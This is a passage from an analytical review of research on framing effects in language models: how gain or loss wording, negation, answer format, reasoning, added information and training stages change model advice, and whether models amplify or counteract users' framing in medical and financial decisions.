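The prompts give the chance of success but not the consequences of success or failure. In the startup prompt, if failure loses the whole $8,000 and success returns $20,000, the average payout is 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000, a gain of $4,000. If success returns only $10,000, the average is $6,000, a loss of $2,000. The prompt is consistent with both cases, so "uncertain" is a good answer.

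That answer is equally good in both frames, so the missing information doesn't justify a change. It may well make changes more common, because a model has to guess what failure would mean and the wording is one of its few clues. A real patient might mention the side effects, and a real investor might have seen the startup's accounts.

### The word "not"

The loss wording adds a negation as well as changing the number, and models are often bad at negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026)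 tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 points depending on how the same negation was worded.

The models in FrameBench-HPS may have been cautious because they missed the "not" and read "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome" as a 40% chance of success.

Missed negations may explain some individual answers, but the results by probability show that they can't be the main cause of the framing effect. When the true chance of success is 20%, the loss wording gives an 80% chance that the action will not work. A model that overlooked the "not" would see an 80% chance of success and should rate the risk lower than under gain wording. Risk scores were instead higher under loss wording, and the increase was larger than at any other probability level.

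The models may treat "not positive" as "harmful", which is harder to rule out. Testing them with the wording "a 40% chance that it will have no effect" would help to settle this.

### Yes, no or uncertain

An adviser would rarely answer any of these questions in one word, so requiring one-word answers may create some changes in advice and hide others. Recent work on medical triage shows how large the effects of answer format can be.

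A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when it had to pick one of four letters, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the study's cases to six newer models in several formats. On the four emergency cases behind the 51.6% figure, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt. When the same cases were presented as a patient's message, the models did so in 50% of prose answers and 21% of single-letter answers.

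All the prose answers that counted as errors still told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers were conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading is above a certain level, which a single-letter answer can't express. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that answers were generated separately for each format, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring.

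The same problem could affect FrameBench-HPS. "Start the treatment if your kidney tests are normal" might become either "yes" or "uncertain", and the frame could change the label without changing the plan. Some evidence suggests that formats act at this late stage, when advice is turned into a label. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined the internals of three small open models and found that information about the urgency of a case was equally easy to detect whether the model was going to answer in prose or by letter, but was much weaker at the point where the model chose the letter.

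The answer words may also matter. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models and found that the largest apparent preferences for yes or no came almost entirely from the word and its position. FrameBench-HPS always lists the options in the same order, so a fixed bias toward "yes" would affect both frames and mostly cancel out. But a "not" in the question might make "no" a more likely reply, and that effect wouldn't cancel out, because only the loss wording contains "not".

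Huang instead let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model turn those decisions into labels. Two different families of models agreed on 99.3% of the labels. Nobody has yet run FrameBench-HPS this way.

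## Does step-by-step reasoning or more information remove the effect?

Reasoning models choose consistently when a question states every payoff and one option has the higher average, but they still respond to wording when there is nothing to calculate. Extra information narrowed the framing gap in most of the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, but widened it in one.

### Twenty models and three gambles

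The main evidence that reasoning helps comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), in which 20 models and 360 Americans faced the same three choices.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

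Each choice had a gain version, in which the outcomes were winnings, and a loss version, in which they were losses. The models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.

The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely matched those of someone who always picks the option with the better average outcome, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered as conversational models, and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues also report that switching between the gain and loss versions barely changed reasoning models' choices but changed conversational models' choices more than people's.

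They measured this with a score for frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |g − (1 − l)|

Here g is the share of answers choosing option A in the gain version, and l is the share choosing it in the loss version. The loss version reverses the sign of the payoffs, so the option with the better average switches too, and the formula uses 1 − l to count a switch as consistent. For example, an 80% chance of winning $5,000 is better on average than a certain $3,500, but a certain loss of $3,500 is better than an 80% chance of losing $5,000.

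The test therefore measures a change of outcomes and not only of wording, since winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different events. This makes the score hard to interpret, as the second gamble shows:

| How someone chooses | Gambles to win | Gambles on a loss | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
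| Takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The pattern that prospect theory predicts for people, shown in the third row, gets a perfect score. A person who is equally cautious about gains and losses gets zero. This scoring may be why people looked less sensitive than conversational models. In the statistical model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the answers, people's choices between losses were close to random, and the score can't fall below 0.5 if l is 50%.

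The reasoning models' high scores are easier to interpret because we also know they nearly always chose the option with the better average outcome. Rewording a gamble doesn't change its average, so framing shouldn't affect a model that chooses this way when the averages differ. A model can't choose this way when the averages are equal or when the question doesn't give enough information to calculate them.

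### When there is nothing to calculate

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the steady reasoning models in that experiment, but in FrameBench-HPS both it and GPT-5 changed their advice in about a third of cases. The most likely explanation is that a model can use multiplication to choose between gambles with stated payoffs, but not to answer a question about a friend's startup that leaves out what success would pay.

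The answer format may also have contributed. Ge and colleagues asked for A or B, while Zhang and colleagues allowed "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and 98% of the changes they counted were to or from "uncertain". If they had counted only reversals between yes and no, both reasoning models would have looked much steadier.

Ge and colleagues' own experiment provides some of the evidence for the calculation explanation. In many questions, they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so a model had to estimate the odds before it could compare the options. The conversational models' choices then moved much further from the option with the better average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely moved, but those of most of the smaller open reasoning models moved a lot. Reasoning apparently helped these smaller models mainly when the question stated the odds, so they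 could calculate the averages directly.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested models on scenarios where no option was better on average, because the safe, moderate and risky options all had the same average payoff. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made significantly different choices in the gain and loss versions of four of the seven scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in five scenarios without its thinking mode and six with it. Models that calculated the averages more often didn't show smaller effects, which makes sense if the calculation only showed that the options were tied. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without a story, the effect disappeared.

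However, Payne's stories changed more than the wording. In the gain version of a sports scenario, the score was tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team was 15 points behind. Across all five models, the share choosing the riskiest play rose from 0.8% in the gain version to 85.6% in the loss version. A coach who is 15 points behind has a good reason to gamble, because playing safe means losing. In a scenario about changing careers, the loss version made every model more cautious. The stories clearly affected the reasoning models, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from framing.

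*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested six biases, including framing, in managerial decisions, which are closer to judgment calls than to arithmetic. It compared reasoning and conversational models from four families. For OpenAI, the comparison was between GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made no reliable difference in any family. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, reasoning models scored 0.03 higher on average, which could be chance. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had calculated almost perfectly in Ge and colleagues' gambles, so the kind of question seems to matter more than the model.

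The study also raised the limit on the models' thinking from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which didn't reliably reduce bias. But Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 437 tokens on average at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of several thousand tokens of thinking. Also, only five of its 30 questions were about framing. In earlier work by Knipper and others, which the study cites, two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did resist framing better than other models.

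In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), another reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave an average answer of 2.49 to the gain version of a framing problem and 2.89 to the loss version. The model was imitating individual survey respondents, so it may have been reproducing the framing effect expected in people.

A cleaner test would add payoffs to the startup question from FrameBench-HPS. The user is considering an $8,000 investment with a 60% chance of success. Suppose failure loses everything:

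- If success returns $20,000, investing has the better average.
- If success returns $13,333, the average is about $8,000, the same as keeping the money.

If reasoning models resist framing because they calculate, their advice should no longer depend on the frame in the first version, but it might still in the second. If the advice still changed with the frame in the first version, this explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

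Testers need to look beyond a model's final choice, which can hide a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined a decision model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option. In an edited version of a classic framing problem, Jev favoured the certain option in all 1,000 responses, whatever the frame, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by about 11 percentage points. Loss wording usually makes people more likely to gamble, and it had raised Jev's probability for the gamble in the original problem. Results from the original problem would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the edited one.

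### Better diagnoses, but still misled

Reasoning might help more with medical questions, because they usually have a correct answer. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, which tests this by adding misleading remarks to US medical licensing exam questions. One example is "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms that you diagnosed with" followed by the wrong disease. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average, and Llama 2 70B's by about 20 points.

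In *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, the reasoning versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B had about four times the odds of answering an exam question correctly as the ordinary versions. But the reasoning version of Llama was more easily misled than the ordinary one by sentences about recent patients and about what doctors most often diagnose. This may be because a model that works through a case at length also works through the misleading sentence.

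These sentences add a claim, so the results are only indirect evidence about framing. The diagnosis doctors make most often is relevant in a real clinic, though it is a weak reason to overrule the patient's symptoms.

### Reading more before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether additional facts would reduce the framing effect in six models that answered without extended reasoning. The models made 11,519 choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each scenario, a safe option saved a third of what was at risk, such as 200 of 600 people, and a gamble saved either everything or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing and side effects.

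The table shows the framing gap for the safe option in percentage points. Every scenario appeared in both frames.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

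Chandramouli and Gernand set an equivalence margin of 10 points, the largest gap they would treat as acceptable. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for a gap had to lie within the margin. Of the 18 gaps with cards, only GPT-4.1's at four cards and Qwen3's at two passed. GPT-4o's gap of 6 points at four cards didn't pass because its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.6.

The improvement may also have little to do with framing, because most of the cards favoured the safe option. They described the gamble as taking effect later or at an uncertain time, having worse side effects and putting more people or property at risk. With no cards, the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs under gain wording, so more arguments for it could change their choices mainly under loss wording. That would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models remained just as sensitive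 to them.

The cards made the safe option more popular, which narrowed Gemini 2.5 Flash's framing gap from 27 points to 7. But Chandramouli and Gernand estimate that loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice about eightfold both with no cards and with four.

The prompt format also changed. With no cards, a model read the scenario and answered immediately. With cards, it first named the ones it wanted and answered in a second turn, so some of the drop between no cards and two may come from the extra turn. The format was the same for two and four cards. When the limit rose from two to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

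The models also saw both frames in the cards, whichever one the scenario used. At the higher limits, models opened the loss-worded "Worst case" card in at least 90% of runs. Cards with equally strong arguments for both options, some in one frame and some in both, would help separate these explanations.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak worded as "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. This may be because the disease problem appeared in their training text, or because the wording mentions deaths explicitly. Testing only the outbreak would have made these models look much more sensitive to framing than they were in the other three scenarios.

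Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students decided how much to read, so those who read more may have been more careful. The loss scenarios also always came last and covered different topics from the gain scenarios.

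### Which stage of training is responsible?

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model to predict a huge amount of mostly human text (pretraining). They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback). Reasoning models also learn from worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics. Researchers have argued that each of these stages causes or reduces models' biases, but the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

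Instruction tuning was suggested early on as a possible cause of framing sensitivity. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) didn't test framing, but it found that three other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

A later experiment suggests that the biases come more from the base model than from the instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including framing. Models built on the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where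 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

Instruction tuning still changed the certainty effect, but the direction depended on the model. The original instruction-tuned version of T5 had a stronger effect than its base model (0.17 compared with 0.09). Tuning moved OLMo's effect from zero to −0.13, which is the opposite of the human bias.

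This is the best experimental evidence that biases begin in pretraining. It doesn't prove that human text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. The groupings were also loose, and they reflect the overall pattern across 32 biases, so framing could be an exception.

The case for human feedback is weaker. Bini and colleagues suggested that it gives models more human preferences, but didn't test this. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that training for safer and more helpful answers reduces a model's appetite for risk. When told to be "risk-loving", a base model averaged 6.16 on an investment question, while a version trained to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.99. A model this cautious might choose the safe option in both frames and so show only a small gap between them, but the experiment didn't vary the frame.

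Ge and colleagues compared related open models to find out why reasoning and conversational models differ. They fitted a measure of how closely each model's choices follow the values it assigns to the options, where 0.01 means nearly random choices and 1,000 is the maximum. For choices between losses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.01 and the version trained for mathematics scored 403. Qwen3-30B scored 0.01 in its conversational version and 1,000 in its reasoning version.

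The developers of the Olmo 3 models publish copies from several stages of training, which helps to narrow down the source of the divide between the two kinds of model. The 7B reasoning model was already close to its final behaviour after the first stage, in which it learned from example solutions. The later stages, including one that trains on preferences between answers, made no systematic difference. This is weak evidence against human feedback as the source.

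There is therefore experimental evidence that mathematical training helps reasoning models handle gambles better. But many of the reasoning versions also write out their working before they answer, so the benefit could come from the training or from the working. The loss versions of the gambles also had different payoffs, so it remains unproven that mathematical training reduces framing effects in the strict sense.

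### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for biases in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the prompt contained a particular feature. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers can then add or subtract the pattern associated with that feature, which is called steering, to test whether it can change the model's answer.

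*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied probes and steering to four families of biases. The probes were 97.8% accurate at identifying prompts that encouraged a bias, and steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering against judgment biases also lowered scores on other tests by up to 19 points. The judgment questions covered anchoring, base rates, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, but not gain-loss framing.

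Two other studies are closer to clinical and financial advice. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that probes could detect how a user had framed a mental health question, including framings they weren't trained on. Steering changed the responses of some models, such as Mistral-7B, but had little effect on others. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could detect whether an investor's gains and losses were final or still on paper, but steering with the pattern it found didn't reliably change how much risk the model took.

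How the pattern is found may explain some of these differences. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) matched Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's internal activity to its risky choices, instead of relying only on contrasts between prompts. Patterns found this way could make the model's choices riskier or more cautious.

None of these experiments locates the effect of survival and mortality framing inside the model. A probe could almost certainly distinguish the two framings because their wording differs. A more useful experiment would remove that difference from the model's internal activity and check whether its recommendation for surgery still changes with the framing.

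## Do models amplify or counteract the framing of their users?

Models could do either, depending on whether the model is more sensitive to wording than the person asking, and on how much that person relies on its advice. No published experiment seems to follow gain and loss wording from a user's question to the user's decision, so the evidence comes from studies of the separate steps.

### From the question to the decision

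A user frames a question, the model frames its answer, and the user then decides. The model amplifies its users' framing if the framing gap in their final decisions is larger than it would have been if they had decided alone, and counteracts it if the gap is smaller.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of patients choose an operation after reading about a 90% survival rate, and 50% choose it after reading about a 10% mortality rate. Their own gap is 20 points. They then describe the operation to a model in the words they read. Half of them do whatever the model recommends, and the other half ignore it. If f is the share who follow the advice, then:

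final gap = f × model's gap + (1 − f) × users' own gap

| Invented model | Recommends the operation, survival wording | Recommends the operation, mortality wording | Model's gap (points) | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 80% | 40% | 40 | 30 |
| Slightly sensitive | 65% | 55% | 10 | 15 |
| Consistent | 60% | 60% | 0 | 10 |

The slightly sensitive model still counteracts its users' framing because it is less sensitive than they are. By the same formula, a model with GPT-4's 63-point gap in the lung cancer case would amplify the framing of physicians with a 34-point gap.

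The formula leaves out the wording of the answer, which can affect even people who ignore the recommendation. Their own gap might grow if the model keeps repeating that 10% of patients die, and shrink if it mentions the 90% who survive. The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to follow any advice. If they only follow advice that matches what they would have done anyway, the model doesn't change the gap.

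### Hopeful and doubtful questions

Patients often ask questions in a way that hints at the answer they expect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (April 2026) tested whether such hints change what a model concludes from the same medical evidence. The researchers used 368 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, and gave each model summaries of the trials along with a question. The questions came in pairs, such as the hopeful "Does X work for Y?" and the doubtful "Does X not work for Y?" In other pairs, the user asked whether the treatment was safe or dangerous, or mentioned a friend for whom it had or hadn't worked.

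The eight models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the medical outcome, or left this uncertain. The researchers counted how often the answers to a hopeful and a doubtful question agreed. For a baseline, they asked the hopeful question twice.

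| Type of exchange | Agreement, hopeful question asked twice | Agreement, hopeful and doubtful questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Both together | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

The effect was statistically significant but small. Answers to identical questions disagreed about 24% of the time, so most of the disagreement between hopeful and doubtful questions was ordinary variation. In the repeated runs of FrameBench-HPS, opposite frames added about 27 percentage points of disagreement to a baseline of 7%. The trial summaries may have made the models less sensitive to framing in the newer experiment. Determining what a set of trials found also takes less judgement than deciding whether to invest in a friend's startup. The measurement was probably noisier too, since Gemini had to interpret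 a paragraph of prose.

In the scripted conversations, the user asked an opening question, cited a friend and some online testimonials, and then asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe (or dangerous). Finally, the user thanked the model for recommending the treatment (or discouraging it), whatever the model had written. The framing effect generally grew from turn to turn, although GPT-5.1 and one version of HuatuoGPT-o1 seemed to be exceptions. Some of this growth may come from the extra claims, since a friend's good experience and a friend's bad experience are different evidence, even if both are weak.

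The researchers expected plain language to make the effect worse, since patients who don't know the medical terms tend to get poorer answers. They rewrote two of the question types at about a fifth-grade reading level and found no detectable difference. But every model still received the same trial summaries, whereas on a real service a vaguer question might retrieve different documents.

These questions, such as "Is X safe?" and "Is X dangerous?", differ in direction, but neither states a risk that could be converted into the other. The trials support the same conclusion either way, so a model that changes its conclusion has made a mistake. The agreement rates, however, don't show which way the answers moved. If doubtful questions produced more pessimistic answers, the models followed the user's framing, whereas more optimistic answers would mean they moved against it, which could counteract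 it.

### A patient with a theory

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who arrive with a diagnosis already in mind, using 1,273 cases from US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o-mini played two versions of the patient, one who described the case fully and one who had settled on a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever seemed to support it. Another model played the doctor, talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers.

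GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with the neutral patient to 73.8% with the biased one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. The other four models, all from 2024, lost 7 to 26 percentage points.

More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's wrong diagnosis, which Zuo and colleagues interpret as a sign of conformity. The figure is limited evidence, because there were only three wrong options and a third of random errors would match. The patient also believed the option rated most plausible and misleading, which the models might have chosen anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the biased patient was supposed to mention the same facts as the unbiased one.

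In another version of the experiment, the reasoning model o1-mini read each finished conversation and made the diagnosis. Accuracy with biased patients then rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models. Part of the gain may reflect o1-mini's skill at exam questions. But accuracy couldn't have risen so much if the patients had left out the important facts, so the models that held the conversations apparently gave those facts too little weight.

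The misleading input adds a claim, as in BiasMedQA, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether models adopt a user's misleading claim than of how they respond to gain and loss frames.

### A patient who is afraid

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) used real cases and newer models in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*. The 67 patients had unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may burst. Doctors can monitor an aneurysm, close it with a clip in open surgery, or fill it with coils passed through a blood vessel. Treatment has its own dangers, so the choice between treating and monitoring is often close. A team of specialists had recommended treatment for 18 patients and monitoring for 49.

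The researchers wrote four versions of every case with the same clinical facts. They gave each version to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro five times and used each model's most common recommendation. The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model recommended treating, by either clipping or coiling.

| Version of the case | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's description | 23 | 29 | 32 |
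| Patient's account, no emotion | 24 | 29 | 21 |
| Patient's account, afraid of treatment | 15 | 29 | 24 |
| Patient's account, afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated | 19 | 32 | 20 |

Claude recommended treatment in four more cases when patients feared going without it than when they feared having it, and ChatGPT did so in three more, as would be expected if the models simply echoed their users. Gemini recommended it in four fewer. Gemini's recommendations changed much more between a clinician's description of the case and the patient's own account, when neither mentioned fear.

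When patients feared treatment, Claude's main change was to go from recommending it to giving no firm recommendation, which happened in ten cases. The reverse never happened. Narayan and colleagues regard this as misplaced caution, because the patient needs clear guidance at that point. That seems too harsh as a general judgment, since a dread of brain surgery can reasonably decide a close case.

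The models kept the same recommendation in 78% to 97% of cases where they gave a firm one both times. Among the recommendations that changed when the patient expressed fear, 18 moved away from the specialists' decision and 10 moved towards it. A split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five if each change were equally likely to go either way, so it is weak evidence for the warning about anxious patients that Narayan and colleagues draw from it. The models also agreed with the specialists in most cases to begin with, so more recommendations could move away from the specialists' decision than towards it.

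Fear had a clearer effect on Gemini's tone. When patients were afraid of leaving the aneurysm alone, 85% of its answers opened with empathy, compared with 40% when they were afraid of treatment. Fewer than 5% gave the recommendation in the first 50 characters, compared with 30%. These answers also used more confident wording than any other group in the comparison. If patients find such answers more persuasive, more of them will follow the advice, which raises f in the formula whether or not the recommendation is right.

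### When the answer changes the frame

A model can also introduce its own frame, for example when it summarises a document. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. On average, 26.42% of the summaries had a different sentiment from their source.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how changes of framing were measured and gives their direction for four models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change of framing.

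For product reviews, between two thirds and four fifths of the changes were to neutral. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the label of 16.0% of reviews, including 7.4% from positive to neutral, 3.9% from negative to neutral, and only 1.4% from negative to positive. A summary that tones down a very positive or very negative review would give the reader less one-sided information, so many of these changes might counteract framing. The results for news interviews were more mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 11.2% of them from negative to neutral, but 8.6% from neutral to negative.

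A changed label isn't always a distortion. In one example, a reviewer starts by praising a tablet and ends by returning it. The review counted as neutral and the summary as negative, because most of the summary was about the tablet's faults and the return. A shopper might reasonably consider the summary fair.

To test whether summaries affect readers, the researchers also had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The published paper describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

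This is the most direct evidence that a model's choice of frame can influence a decision, but it doesn't apply to a typical summary. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, changes from negative to positive made up only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries. If 2% of summaries each raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be 0.64 points. Milder changes could add to that, or cancel it out where they tone down praise. Most of the models were small, such as Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and the participants didn't spend money.

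Measuring sentiment is a poor substitute for studying risk statements, because a summary could keep the tone of a medical leaflet and still omit one of two probabilities. There seems to be no dedicated study of how often chatbots give only one side of a risk, or of whether this changes their readers' decisions.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study, where annotators noticed that the written answers to gain and loss wording differed. The answers therefore keep some of the user's framing.

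### Do people act on what they read?

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision with real consequences. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person, and some got no advice. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers and were more likely to give an opinion. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. Even so, donation decisions didn't differ between the groups.

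If that held for medical and financial advice, f would be close to zero and a model would have little to amplify or counteract. But it may not hold, because people have usually formed some view about giving to charity, whereas a patient may never have thought about aneurysms. Group averages can also hide changes in opposite directions.

A chatbot might affect its users' framing gap without giving any advice. In Pilli and Nallur's *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a chatbot gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems. These included a version of the disease problem and one that gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. The participants showed framing effects, as people do when they answer such problems on paper.

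Before each problem, the chatbot either asked easy yes-or-no questions about topics such as music or gave the participant a demanding comparison of performers. In the demanding conversation, it described one performer's shows, pay and rating, described later performers relative to earlier ones, and told the participant to remember the details. People reported more mental effort after the demanding conversation, and some of the biases became stronger.

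A long answer full of figures could therefore leave a user more open to framing than a short one, even if the answer is balanced. This extrapolates from an experiment in which the chatbot was deliberately taxing, whereas a good adviser would try to be clear. Pilli and Nallur also asked models to predict each person's choice from the conversation and some demographic details. The results were mixed, but in several problems the conversation made the predictions significantly more accurate. A service that could tell which users were likely to be swayed could use this to help them or to sell them something.

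### Investment advice compared with what?

Studies of financial advice seem to disagree about whether models make investors' mistakes worse. In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. The imaginary investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and had a low, medium or high willingness to take risks. The researchers ran each of the 27 combinations of model and investor ten times.

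They compared the recommended portfolios with a cheap fund that tracks shares around the world. The models' advice was worse on all five risks they measured:

- too much money in US companies
- too much in a few industries
- chasing recent trends
- too much in actively managed investments
- higher fees

Adding instructions meant to remove these biases only partly helped.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers year after year. They compared the results with life-cycle theory, economists' account of how people should save and invest to keep their spending fairly steady over a lifetime.

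Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to that standard than their current behaviour does. More than 99% of people would own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and almost everyone over 30 would have substantial savings. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. But under the advice, simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retired people spent too little.

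Both findings can be true, because the studies use different points of comparison. Advice can be riskier than a world index fund and still be better than what most people do with their money. The definition of amplification compares users' decisions with and without the model, so current behaviour is the more relevant baseline. Winder and colleagues show that models reproduce familiar investing mistakes, but their study included no investors, so it can't show that anyone's mistakes grew.

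The models and prompts also differed. GPT-5.2 is much newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Winder and colleagues asked for a table with each investment's name and ticker symbol (its stock-market code), which may have encouraged the models to pick individual companies.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that advice depended on who had written the prompt. Simulated wealth at retirement was around 5% higher with prompts written by men than with those written by women. It was higher by a similar amount with prompts from people who knew more about finance, and with prompts from people who had used language models before.

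To find out why the model recommended different shareholdings to men and women, the researchers took prompts that didn't mention the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man" at random. About two thirds of the difference came from men and women writing different prompts, and the other third came from the model responding differently to the label.

The simulation suggests amplification, since differences in how people ask become differences in how much money they end up with, but it doesn't establish it. The prompts differed in facts and goals as well as wording, and the simulation assumed that everyone followed the advice completely (f = 1). If men and women who invest without a model end up more than 5% apart, a 5% difference would mean that the model had narrowed the gap.

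### Discussing a mistake is different from correcting it

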